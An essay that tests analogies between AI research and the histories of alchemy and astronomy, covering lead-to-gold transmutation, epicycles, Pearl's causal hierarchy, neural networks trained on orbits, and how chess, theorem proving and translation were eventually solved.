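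Physicists eventually made gold from other metals, though not by the alchemists' methods. Jowett (2025), in *Alchemy by pure light*, recounts that researchers at Harvard's cyclotron, a particle accelerator, made gold in 1940 by bombarding mercury with fast neutrons. A physicist quoted by Gibney (2025) says that an older accelerator at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, turned lead into gold between 2002 and 2004.

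In 2025 the team that runs CERN's ALICE detector reported measurements of a new way to turn lead into gold. The Large Hadron Collider sends lead nuclei past one another at almost the speed of light. When two nuclei narrowly miss, each one's intense electric field can knock a few protons and neutrons out of the other. A lead nucleus that loses one, two or three protons becomes thallium, mercury or gold, and ALICE counted how often each loss occurred. According to CERN's *ALICE detects the conversion of lead into gold at the LHC*, the collider's four main experiments created about 86 billion gold nuclei between 2015 and 2018. Together they weighed 29 trillionths of a gram, and each lasted a tiny fraction of a second before it hit the equipment and broke apart.

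The alchemists therefore failed because their method was limited. Their goal was possible, but no chemical recipe could have achieved it. Dreyfus accepted this in 1965 and named the nucleus as one of the deeper levels that people had to reach first.

But this is true only of making gold itself. Alchemists also hoped to get rich, and Jowett notes that the purified lead CERN uses costs more by weight than gold. Cost also matters for AGI, which, as defined earlier, must do its work at no greater cost than a human. A machine that matched people only at enormous expense would be like CERN's gold, a success in principle that failed to deliver what people had wanted.

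The energy needed to transmute metals also gives some support to those who blame AI's early failures on small computers. The heat of a furnace fell short of that energy by a factor of about 70 million, and alchemists had no way to discover this. The gap in computing power between an AI laboratory's computer in 1960 and a large data centre in 2026 is even wider, at a factor of about 700 trillion. A goal can look impossible to people working with a shortage that large. However, a bigger furnace would not have been enough, and physicists had to invent the accelerator.

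### What historians now say about alchemy

Recent work has revised the view of alchemy as magic or delusion that historians held for much of the 20th century. *The Problem of Alchemy* (Newman, 2015) explains that "alchemy" and "chymistry" meant much the same thing in early modern England. Chymists used experiments to refine ores, make pigments, acids and medicines, and try to make gold. Isaac Newton worked on transmutation (turning one metal into another) for about thirty years. Robert Boyle, a founder of modern chemistry, also searched for the philosopher's stone, and the philosophers Leibniz and Locke took a serious interest in alchemy.

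Alchemists had a reason to think they could turn one metal into another. Principe (2017), in *Rêves d'or*, writes that they thought all metals were compounds of the same ingredients, differing only in the purity and proportions of those ingredients. If so, changing the proportions should change one metal into another. Some experiments seemed to support this idea. Principe, a chemist and historian, followed a 17th-century recipe by sealing gold and specially prepared mercury in a flask and heating it in sand. *Alchemy May Not Have Been the Pseudoscience We All Thought It Was*, in Smithsonian magazine, reports that he came in one morning to find a tree of gold filling the flask. Someone who believed that gold could grow from a seed, as wheat does, would have found this very encouraging.

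Yudkowsky was therefore wrong to suggest that alchemists had no causal account, though the one they had was mistaken. His request for precise predictions was better justified, because alchemists found ways to fit new results into their theory. A field can evidently have a theory that its best minds accept and still pursue a method that cannot work.

Evidence did not end the search either. Principe (2015), in *Transmuting Chymistry into Chemistry*, found that the theoretical arguments against transmutation had hardly changed since the 13th century. The newer idea that all substances consist of the same basic matter strengthened belief in transmutation, because it suggested that anything could become anything else. He argues that gold-making disappeared from public chemistry in the 1720s because the French Academy of Sciences wanted chemistry to be respectable. Ministers had already forbidden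 the Academy's chemists to work on it. One of them explained in 1692 that the king did not want people to think his coins contained manufactured gold. The Academy's secretary, Bernard de Fontenelle, then spent years denouncing gold-makers as frauds.

Principe found from private papers that nearly all the Academy's chemists kept trying to make gold, or defending the possibility, until about 1770. One of them, Guillaume-François Rouelle, had a secret laboratory in Paris for this work. AI researchers were less secretive than these chemists after the funding cuts of the 1970s, but many stopped calling their work "AI". In both cases, the field's loss of standing was a poor guide to what its scientists had shown.

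Hopes of making gold revived in the 19th century, again for scientific reasons. Chemists had found more than sixty elements, which seemed too many to be truly basic, and their atomic weights appeared to be whole multiples of hydrogen's. In 1852 a French chemist, Cyprien-Théodore Tiffereau, told the Academy that he had made gold in Mexico by exposing an alloy of copper and silver to nitric acid and sunlight. Three leading chemists formed a committee to examine the claim. When Tiffereau could not repeat the result in France, he suggested that the sunlight there was too weak. After the discovery in 1890 of microbes that convert nitrogen compounds, he suggested that microbes present in Mexico but not in France had helped to make the gold. AI researchers who blame every failure on too little computing power risk explaining away their failures in the same way.

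The new history also weakens Shneiderman's complaint about wasted money. Princes could not have paid chemists instead of alchemists, because the same people did both kinds of work. Newman notes that leading chemists of the 18th century still used the alchemists' apparatus and substances and held largely the same theories of matter. He also argues that Newton's work on light drew on Boyle's chemical experiments. Boyle had taken substances apart and put them back together, and Newton did the same with white light. Newton also borrowed Boyle's unusual word for this, "redintegration".

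This history makes alchemy a poor example of a field in which people learned nothing for centuries. It does not prove that the search for gold was worthwhile, because chymistry covered much more than gold-making, and some of its useful results would have come from work on metals, dyes and medicines anyway.

### What an alchemist could have inferred in 1600

By 1600 people had been trying to make gold for about thirteen centuries, counting from the Egyptian alchemist Zosimos. Suppose a careful alchemist had known of every attempt and recognised every reported success as a mistake or a fraud. He could reasonably have concluded that the known recipes did not work and that a similar new one would probably fail too. A prince relying on his advice would have been right to refuse to pay for it.

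An alchemist could not have concluded from his failures that nobody would ever make gold from lead. He would have failed whether his recipe was wrong, his furnace was too cool, his theory of metals was false, or the task was impossible. To tell these explanations apart, he would have had to change the conditions and see whether his results improved. But he could make his furnace only somewhat hotter, and he needed tens of millions of times more energy. AI researchers were in a similar position between 1960 and 1990, when most of them used computers of about the same speed. Their failures were good evidence about what their programs could do on those machines, but weak evidence about what would happen under conditions nobody had tried.

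An alchemist in 1600 could not have predicted when someone would make gold, either. It took another 340 years and depended on the discovery of the atomic nucleus, which his theory did not include. Dreyfus wrote that alchemists should have left their retorts and looked for the true structure of the problem. This advice was partly right, because physicists found the answer by studying matter in general and did not need to be looking for gold. But nobody in 1600 could have known where to look, and later scientists built on chemistry that came partly from the alchemists' experiments.

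An explanation of why every recipe must fail finally ruled out chemical gold-making. But even a well-supported claim of impossibility can go too far. Principe reports that by the end of the 19th century the Academy had lost interest in transmutation because its members thought it was settled that metals were elements. They were right that chemists could not change one metal into another, but physicists soon found that some elements change into others by themselves, through radioactive decay.

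Dreyfus tried to give this kind of explanation for digital computers, arguing that they cannot handle ambiguous information. If he had been right, AI would have been in the same position as alchemy, with endless possible programs to try and none that could work. But digital computers have since learned to translate and to recognise faces, which in his comparison is equivalent to making gold. Nobody has found a barrier in computing comparable to the energy gap that stopped the alchemists, between a few electronvolts and 8 million.

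AI also differs from alchemy in how researchers can measure progress. The right measure for alchemists would have been the number of protons removed from a lead nucleus, which was still zero after thirteen centuries. A yellow alloy was no closer to gold than lead was. By contrast, a chess program that beats a club player can do part of what a champion does, and a program that translates simple text well can do part of what a translator does. Since AGI means doing virtually any cognitive task, each task that machines master is part of the goal, though the remaining tasks may need something that the mastered ones did not.

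Alchemy is still a warning to optimists, because its central method could never have worked, even though it had useful products, brilliant practitioners and a respectable theory. Those things therefore can't show that today's AI methods will lead to AGI. But a critic who says they won't must explain what stops them, because even in alchemy's case, no one could have learned what the obstacle was from the long record of failure.

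## How the history of astronomy is used, and what it supports

Alchemists never reached their goal, so alchemy mostly provides warnings. The history of astronomy includes failed theories, successful theories, and at least one famous claim of impossibility that turned out to be wrong. People on different sides of the argument about AI can therefore all find support in it.

### Epicycles and the General Problem Solver

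Dreyfus compared Newell and Simon with the ancient astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe. Seen from the Earth, Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but about every two years it turns back for some weeks. A planet moving steadily around the Earth on one circle would never do this. Greek astronomers therefore supposed that each planet moves around a small circle, the epicycle, while the centre of that circle moves around a larger one. With the Earth at the origin, the planet's position at time t is

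x = R cos(at) + r cos(bt), y = R sin(at) + r sin(bt)

where R and r are the sizes of the two circles, and a and b set the speeds. According to a letter in the journal Inference, epicycles and off-centre circles were the usual model of the Sun's and Moon's motion for the 300 years from Hipparchus to Ptolemy. The method predicts positions fairly well, but it is too flexible. Anyone who adds enough circles can match any repeating path as closely as they like, so a good fit is weak evidence that planets really move this way.

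Dreyfus thought that Newell and Simon were protecting their theory of human thought in the same way. Their comparison of the General Problem Solver with a person thinking aloud had another mismatch besides the corrected step described earlier. It involved a rule for inferring either A or B from "A and B". The person drew both conclusions together, while the program drew them in separate rounds. Newell and Simon suggested that the person might have followed the program's steps without mentioning them. Dreyfus replied that a program able to draw both conclusions at once would first have to decide when this was appropriate. That would add more steps that the person had not reported, so changing the program this way would make the mismatch worse.

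Newell and Simon said their program completely explained the person's behaviour "with five exceptions of varying degrees of seriousness". Dreyfus asked what people would have thought of Galileo if his law of falling bodies had held for all but five objects. He accepted that scientists can keep a theory with exceptions as a working hypothesis, or show why the exceptions are to be expected under the theory. But he thought Newell and Simon had announced a general theory without doing either.

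Galileo is an awkward example for Dreyfus, because the law of falling bodies does have exceptions. A feather falls more slowly than a stone. Galileo attributed this to air resistance, which nobody could check in a vacuum until after his death. His defence was better than Newell and Simon's because it implied that the exceptions would be light, bulky objects.

The popular story that astronomers kept adding epicycles over the centuries is also doubtful. Still Water's *AI Planetary World Model Error (Harvard/MIT)* likens neural networks to ancient models with as many as 80 epicycles. But the historian Owen Gingerich recalculated a widely used set of medieval tables and found that their makers had used Ptolemy's original scheme, with one epicycle for each planet.

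The comparison with astronomy works best against the claim that the General Problem Solver thinks as people do. It provides little evidence about what machines can achieve, since a navigator can use tables based on epicycles without believing that epicycles exist. Dreyfus acknowledged that his criticism did not affect the weaker claim that computers could reproduce intelligent behaviour by other means.

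### Building a star

Yudkowsky argued that AI's bad reputation comes from the field's promises rather than its difficulty, and gave the example of astronomers, who never promised to build a star. His point is valid but limited, because astronomers study stars and have no reason to promise to build one.

Research on fusion power is a closer match, since it aims to produce energy on Earth by the kind of reaction that powers the Sun. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that within two decades people would find a way to control the release of fusion energy, but no fusion power station existed in 1975 or for decades afterwards. Physicists already knew which reactions power the Sun when Bhabha made his prediction, so researchers can overpromise even when they understand the basic science. Yudkowsky could answer that they did not yet understand what they needed to, which was how to confine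 the hot gas. Either way, the missed dates did not show that fusion power was impossible.

### Babylonian prediction and Greek models

Judea Pearl, a UCLA computer scientist who helped develop the mathematics of cause and effect, used ancient astronomy to argue that machine learning has an intrinsic limit. His 2018 paper, *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, takes the comparison from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Babylonian astronomers were "masters of black-box prediction" and far more accurate than the Greeks. They worked from patterns in long records. For example, eclipses repeat after 223 lunar months, or about 18 years, and one can predict them from this cycle without knowing what an eclipse is. Greek astronomers preferred to imagine what the heavens were made of, and some pictured the stars as holes through which people saw a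 celestial fire.

Pearl argued that this wild speculation led Eratosthenes to measure the Earth, which a Babylonian "curve-fitter" would never have thought of doing. In the traditional account, the Sun at noon on midsummer's day was directly overhead at Syene in Egypt and a fiftieth of a circle from overhead at Alexandria, 5,000 stadia to the north. If the Earth is round and the Sun very distant, its circumference is 50 × 5,000, or 250,000 stadia. But the same measurements fit a flat Earth with the Sun about 40,000 stadia above it. Eratosthenes got his answer by combining the measurements with a model of the Earth. Pearl told the story again in *The Limitations of Opaque Learning Machines* (2019), his chapter in a collection of essays on AI.

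Behind the story is a mathematical argument. Pearl sorts questions into three levels:

- Association is about what one observation suggests about another, such as what a symptom suggests about a disease.
- Intervention is about what will happen if someone acts, such as banning cigarettes.
- Counterfactuals are about what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Suppose people with bad headaches are more likely to take aspirin. In raw data the aspirin may look useless, because those who take it were worse off to begin with. If severity is the only thing that affects both taking aspirin and recovering, the true effect follows from

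P(y | do(x)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(y | x, z) P(z)

Here do(x) means that someone makes x happen, y is recovery and z is severity. The formula compares people with equally bad headaches, then averages the results, weighted by how common each severity is. Every number on the right comes from observation, but in this example no amount of the same data could confirm or refute the assumption that severity is the only common factor. Pearl concluded that "human-level AI cannot emerge solely from model-blind learning machines."

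Pearl's mathematics is sound, but the history is less tidy than he made it. The Antikythera mechanism, a Greek calculating device, had gears that reproduced an epicycle, but it also used a 19-year cycle to relate months to years. USC Dornsife's *Children of the Cosmos* quotes a classicist who traces much of the knowledge built into the device to Babylon. The Greeks did best when they combined their geometry with Babylonian records. This fits Pearl's proposal to combine data and models better than it fits his contrast between two rival schools.

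Whether Pearl's limit applies to today's AI depends on what it learns from. A program that saw only sales figures could not work out the effect of doubling the price. Language models learn from text, which includes reports of experiments and people's explanations of causes. By Pearl's rule, such information can be used to answer questions about interventions. He wrote in 2018 that no learning machine in operation could say what would happen if a government banned cigarettes. A language model can now give a reasoned answer based on what people have written about smoking. It may reason badly about a case that nobody has written about, but the theorem doesn't imply that it must.

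In *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*, Pearl (2021) restated his view as a choice between fitting data and interpreting it, and recommended balancing the two. He also described an exchange with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, about whether causal reasoning might be just a special kind of inductive bias. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some conclusions when the data leave several open. Pearl thought researchers should start from the theory of causes and supplement it with machine learning.

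### A neural network trained on orbits

An experiment tested a similar question with real astronomy. In the early 17th century, Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions very accurately. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also covers falling objects and tides. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a neural network that had learned to predict orbits would make the same advance.

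They used Newton's laws to simulate solar systems with up to ten planets, and turned the planets' positions into 10 million sequences. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast that repeated the planet's last position. At 100 steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

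Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet. They reasoned that a network which had learned Newtonian mechanics would need few examples. When they supplied 1 percent of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test on 10,000 simulated systems, they used a program to search for a formula that described the network's predictions. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to m<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub>/r<sup>2</sup>, where m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are the masses and r is the distance. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples, including cos(cos(2.19m<sub>1</sub>)), which does not depend on distance. When the researchers gave a simple comparison program the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

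The same pattern appeared in the board game Othello. Networks that almost always chose legal moves often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the incorrect board usually allowed the same legal moves as the true one. The networks had apparently learned only as much about the board as their training task required.

One objection is that the orbits gave the network little evidence for Newton's laws over Kepler's. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet followed a perfect ellipse. A small planet's mass then has almost no effect on its path, so the network could learn little about that mass. Vafa and colleagues partly met this objection by training another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the masses do affect the motion. The formula for that network's force predictions was also wrong. But Newton had much more to work from than positions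 in the sky, including Galileo's work on falling bodies.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to large AI systems. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects to the term "foundation model", which normally means a large model trained on a lot of data and useful for many purposes. This one was trained only on orbits. Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at 10 of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the remaining forces were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and all three models are now old. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says the team asked only whether AI had so far made the leap from prediction to understanding, not whether it could.

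Seven months later, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues at Stanford traced part of the failure to choices in the network's design (*From Kepler to Newton*, 2026). Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate symbol, so the network began training with no information about which intervals were close together. It learned this only roughly, and a network that represents positions poorly cannot calculate distances or forces accurately.

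Liu and colleagues therefore gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first its small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training made the network more robust. They then varied how many past positions it could see. In Newton's theory two are enough when the time step Δt is short:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)<sup>2</sup>

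The acceleration depends only on where the planet is now. To find out what the networks had learned, the researchers tested how accurately a linear formula could calculate certain quantities from the networks' internal activity. A score of 1 means the calculation was perfect.

| Past positions the network could see | Score for gravitational force | Score for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
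| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

When the network was given only a short stretch of the past, it represented the force, as Newton did, but when given a longer stretch it represented the ellipse, as Kepler did. So the original failure was a limit of the method, and small changes removed much of it.

The result still gives Pearl some support. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's theory, so people supplied an important part of the model. Every orbit in their data had the same central mass, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. Vafa and colleagues had also warned that a network may not use a quantity in new tasks even if that quantity can be read from its activity. The Keplerian network, which was given more positions, made better predictions, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have kept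 it. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian network to do better in situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this.

### Comte and the composition of the stars

In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people could determine the shapes, distances, sizes and motions of the heavenly bodies but would never by any means learn their chemical composition. People debating AI don't usually cite this example, but it is a useful test case because a well-informed person clearly claimed that there was an intrinsic limit and gave a reason.

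Comte reasoned that we can examine the stars only by sight, which was true in his time, but he wrongly assumed that light carries no information about chemistry. In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each element gives off light of particular colours when heated. Kirchhoff realised that a cooler gas absorbs the same colours from light passing through it, leaving dark lines in the spectrum. By matching the lines in sunlight with those of known elements, he identified sodium and iron in the Sun. Within a few years William Huggins and William Miller had identified elements in bright stars the same way.

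The evidence was already available when Comte wrote. Joseph Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of dark lines in sunlight by 1815 and later saw lines in the light of stars, but nobody knew what they meant. To refute Comte, scientists had to discover the connection between the lines and the elements, and better telescopes alone would not have been enough.

Claims about AI can fail in the same way. Dreyfus argued that digital computers accept only discrete data, which is true, and that such data cannot capture an ambiguous situation, which he had not established. Pearl's theorem about observational data is also true, but applying it to machines that learn from human writing is doubtful. When someone claims that a machine can never do something, it helps to find the premise about what the available information can't contain and ask how anyone knows it.

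### Telling a patched theory from a maturing one

Dreyfus's comparison assumes that people can recognise a bad repair to a theory, but 19th-century astronomers could not. Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted, and Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. In 1846 observers found Neptune within a degree of the place he had calculated. Mercury's orbit also disagreed slightly with the theory, and in 1859 Le Verrier suggested that unseen matter near the Sun was the cause. Astronomers searched for a planet there for decades and named it Vulcan, but it did not exist. In 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's motion by replacing Newton's theory of gravity.

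Le Verrier made much the same repair both times. Nobody could have told from the reasoning alone which one was right, but astronomers knew from both where to look. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a general standard along these lines in 1970. A research programme is progressive if changes to its theory lead to new predictions and some of these come true. It is degenerating if the changes only account for what people already know.

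By this standard, Newell and Simon's proposed repair could not be judged until someone tried it. They could have added the hindsight to their program, recorded new people solving new problems, and checked whether the program predicted when those people would go back. Hand-written translation rules did poorly because a rule that chose the right meaning of "pen" would not help with "bow". Language models have done better because training larger models has improved performance on many tasks that nobody had specifically worked on.

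But even a successful new prediction can mislead. *Why aren't there more AlphaFolds?* compares Kepler's law relating a planet's distance from the Sun to the length of its year with a rule that Johann Bode published about 150 years later. Bode's rule gives the distances of the planets beyond Mercury, in multiples of the Earth's distance, as 0.4 + 0.3 × 2<sup>n</sup>, where n is 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth and so on.

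| Body | Year of discovery | Distance by Bode's rule | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranus | 1781 | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Ceres, in the gap between Mars and Jupiter | 1801 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Neptune | 1846 | 38.8 | 30.1 |

By 1801 Bode's rule had passed two tests that Bode could not have arranged, so an astronomer had good reason to take it seriously. Neptune, discovered later, did not fit it. Kepler's law was also a pattern fitted to data without an explanation, but it became one of the foundations of Newton's theory. Repeated success on new cases is good evidence that a method will work on more cases of the same kind, but much weaker evidence that it will work far beyond them, as developers need it to if they hope to get from today's models to AGI.

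### Choosing examples whose endings are known

All these comparisons use episodes whose outcomes are known. Dreyfus could choose epicycles as his example of a patched theory because he knew that astronomers had abandoned them. Someone who wanted to encourage Newell and Simon could have chosen the discovery of Neptune. Writers also give the same astronomers different roles to suit their arguments. Greek astronomers fail in Dreyfus's comparison and succeed in Pearl's. Kepler, who got rid of epicycles, is the example of mere curve-fitting in the experiments with neural networks.

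Mistaken claims of impossibility are also more likely to be retold than correct ones. A single success can refute a mistaken claim, which eventually makes a good story, whereas a correct claim stays open unless someone proves it, however many attempts fail. Suppose writers had made 100 such claims about astronomy and 10 had turned out to be wrong. If historians retell nine of those 10 but only nine of the other 90, half of the 18 claims a reader meets will be wrong, although only a tenth of all the claims were. Comte's mistake therefore shows how a confident argument for a limit can fail, but we can't use it to estimate how often such arguments fail.

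To estimate how often unsolved or supposedly impossible problems are later solved, a historian would have to choose the cases before knowing how they ended. The historian could take every such problem listed in a textbook or survey from a certain year, then find out what happened to each. The same method would work for AI, because Dreyfus and his opponents listed tasks that the programs of the 1960s could not do.

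## What finally solved the problems that defeated early AI

Dreyfus divided the AI research of 1965 into game playing, problem solving, language translation and pattern recognition. He wanted to show that all four areas had stalled, so he can't have picked them because their problems were later solved. That makes them a fairer sample than the stories from chemistry and astronomy. The sample is still small, and it includes only problems that researchers of the time thought worth attempting.

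Each area also needs a standard of success from the same period. For chess and mathematics, Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would become world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. For translation, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's standard was output as good as a qualified translator's, with no human editing. For pattern recognition, the standard is a program that can work out for itself which features of an image to test. Dreyfus quoted Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser's complaint that no program could do this.

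### Games

Chess programmers of the 1960s had no good rule for deciding which moves to ignore. Dreyfus quoted Newell's first idea, which was to have the machine occasionally look, at random, for combinations that sacrifice a queen. Dreyfus replied that it should look for a sacrifice when the position warranted one, but no programmer could specify when that was.

IBM's Deep Blue won mainly by examining more positions. Its ancestor, Chiptest, could evaluate 50,000 positions a second, or 9 million in the three minutes a tournament player has for an average move. According to *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, Chiptest easily beat many other programs but came nowhere near beating a world champion. Faster processors and more custom chips multiplied the speed by 4,000, to about 200 million positions a second. Using Shannon's estimate of 30 legal moves per position and assuming the best possible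 pruning, looking one move further multiplies the work by √30, or about 5.5. The 4,000-fold gain was therefore worth fewer than five extra moves, counting each player's moves separately. Deep Blue lost a match to Kasparov in 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½.

McCarthy was "rather dismissive" of this victory, according to Communications of the ACM. IBM's team had met Simon's standard with a kind of search that programmers knew in the 1960s, a far faster machine, and a formula for judging positions that grandmasters helped improve. The machine won without zeroing in on promising areas the way Dreyfus thought people do.

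The same approach did not work for Go. A player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, so there are about 244 trillion (250<sup>6</sup>) ways to play the next six moves, compared with 729 million in chess. A chess program can also roughly estimate who is ahead by counting the pieces, but Go has no such simple measure.

AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, used neural networks to address both difficulties. A policy network proposed promising moves, and a value network estimated who would win from a given position. The researchers trained the networks on human experts' games and then on games the program played against itself. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver 2016) reports that, without looking ahead, the networks played as well as leading programs that simulated thousands of random games. With search added, AlphaGo won 99.8 percent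 of its games against other programs and beat the European champion 5–0, a feat that people had thought was at least ten years away. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1.

DeepMind then trained a system without human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which was given only the rules and began with random play. Within 24 hours it was superhuman at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), and it beat a champion program in each. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while its opponent, Stockfish, examined about 70 million. AlphaZero needed less computation for search during play, but only after a great deal of computation in training, when thousands of specialised chips generated the practice games.

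AlphaZero comes close to what Dreyfus said was missing from early AI. Its network picks out a few promising moves before the search begins, and no programmer wrote down how to choose them. In *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) likens this to Dreyfus's fringe consciousness, though he adds that AlphaZero still considers several orders of magnitude more positions than a human expert. The skill is also narrow. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that one design learned chess, shogi and Go, but a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

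### Problem solving and theorem proving

Early theorem provers received more praise than their theorems deserved. W. R. Ashby, a leading authority on thinking machines, wrote that Gelernter's geometry program had found a proof the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. The theorem was that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. The proof was that if AB = AC, then triangle ABC matches its mirror image ACB side for side, so the angles at B and C are equal. Dreyfus found that this proof was credited to Pappus, who lived around 300 AD.

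According to Dreyfus, the obstacle was that a program could search only after a person had decided which steps were essential. He also mentioned that Hao Wang's program did better than the Logic Theorist without any heuristics. In less than five minutes, it proved all 52 theorems that Newell, Shaw and Simon had chosen. Wang could do this because the theorems belonged to a simple branch of logic, in which a fixed procedure can always decide whether a statement is true. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no such procedure exists for the richer logic that most mathematics needs.

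Mathematicians had wondered since the 1930s whether the Robbins axioms, a short set of equations, were enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In October 1996, William McCune's program EQP, at Argonne National Laboratory, proved that they were, after deriving new equations from old ones for about eight days. Programs of this kind remained useful in parts of algebra and logic, but in most of mathematics they still failed because of the combinatorial explosion.

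Language models made much wider progress possible in the 2020s. Developers trained them on mathematical writing, then rewarded them for correctly solving problems whose answers another program could check. A model trained this way has learned from experience which steps are likely to help, which Newell, Shaw and Simon had to specify by hand. In May 2024 Wollowski still thought neural networks outperformed people in all of Dreyfus's four areas except problem solving. A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI.

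The main change was the method, though it needed the computing power and text collections of the 2020s. Researchers developed it without first discovering a theory of mathematical insight.

### Translation and the box in the pen

Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, used the story of Little John's toy box to show what a translator must know. His argument about "The box was in the pen" runs as follows:

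1. A translator into most languages must choose between a writing pen and a playpen. Every competent reader of the story chooses the playpen.
2. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped to start research on machine translation, had suggested looking at N words on either side of an unclear word. If N is large enough, he thought, the meaning is certain. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true for an intelligent reader, but that Weaver had assumed without argument that it was also true for a machine.
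3. The reader relies on the objects' relative sizes, which the story never mentions.
4. A machine would therefore need the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel called chimerical.
5. Even an encyclopedia would not be enough, because people know more facts than anyone could list. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

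Macklovitch (1995) repeated that knowing the usual sizes of pens and boxes is not enough, because a translator must also reason about what follows when one object is inside another.

Bar-Hillel also explained why partial success was misleading. Suppose a Russian sentence of twenty words has tens of thousands of possible English renderings, and a program settles the meaning of sixteen words. If the other four have three meanings each, only 3<sup>4</sup>, or 81, renderings remain. The program seems nearly finished because it has ruled out over 99 percent of the renderings, but a fifth of the words are still unsettled. He called this the "80% fallacy" and expected the remaining 20 percent to take many times the effort of the first 80, with a few percent out of reach forever. He advised letting machines produce drafts and paying people to correct them.

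His forecasts became more pessimistic and much less accurate over time. Bar-Hillel (1953) wrote that fully automatic translation would require storage for "trillions of bits of information", programs that improve by learning, or both. Bar-Hillel (1962) thought it "quite certain" that machine quality would never approach that of qualified translators, even for scientific text.

The first learning methods for translation were statistical. Around 1990, researchers at IBM used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, published in English and French, to estimate how likely each word in one language was to correspond to each word in the other. Thirty years earlier, Bar-Hillel's *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960) had included a section against overestimating statistics and the "Empirical Approach". Google switched its main translation service to neural networks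 in 2016, and in 2017 its researchers introduced the transformer and tested it on translation.

A transformer represents each word as a list of numbers and repeatedly updates that list using the other words. In simplified form, the update for "pen" is

new numbers for "pen" = w<sub>1</sub>v<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>v<sub>2</sub> + …, where w<sub>j</sub> = e<sup>s<sub>j</sub></sup> / (e<sup>s<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>s<sub>2</sub></sup> + …)

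Here v<sub>j</sub> holds information about word j, and s<sub>j</sub> is a score for how much that word matters to "pen". The network learns during training how to calculate both. For example, with made-up scores of 2 for "box", 1 for "toy" and 0 for "the", the weights are 67, 24 and 9 percent. After many such updates, the numbers for "pen" differ from what they would be in a sentence about ink. When the network then produces French, it gives a high probability to *parc*, a playpen, and a low one to *stylo*.

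The network also receives each word's position. This helps with another of Bar-Hillel's examples, in which a program that checks only which words are nearby treats "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" the same way.

Nobody had to write the encyclopedia, because a network trained to predict the words in a huge collection of text must learn a great deal about where people keep toys and what fits inside what. Wollowski explains that the network stores these cues in its connection strengths, not in a list.

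A correct translation of the famous sentence is weak evidence, because current models have almost certainly read discussions of it. New sentences are a better test. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed using pairs of sentences that differ by a word or so. In one pair, a trophy won't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, or because "it" is too small. The change alters what "it" refers to, and the reader has to think about size to work out which object is meant. By 2019 a language model got about 90 percent of the original set right, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A model could answer some of them from word associations alone, so this score somewhat overstates how well the model reasoned.

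Bar-Hillel was right that good translation requires knowledge of the world, but wrong that no imaginable program could have it. He also seems to have overestimated the storage that translation needs. The larger of the first two transformers had 213 million connection strengths, which fit into less than 7 billion bits. Later language models take up trillions of bits, but they do much more than translate.

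In 2026 people routinely read unedited machine translations of ordinary text between major languages. Publishers and courts still want a human translator for work where a mistake would have serious consequences, and quality is lower in languages with little written text. Machines therefore meet Bar-Hillel's standard for many documents but not for all.

### Pattern recognition and the perceptron

People recognise a letter even if it is tilted, broken or smudged. Dreyfus argued that a machine would need to search a list of distinguishing traits, and that this search would become unmanageable as the patterns grew more complex. He compared machines to brain-injured patients who could recognise a triangle only by counting its sides. He mentioned one program, by Uhr and Vossler, that generated its own tests for images, but it recognised only five letters.

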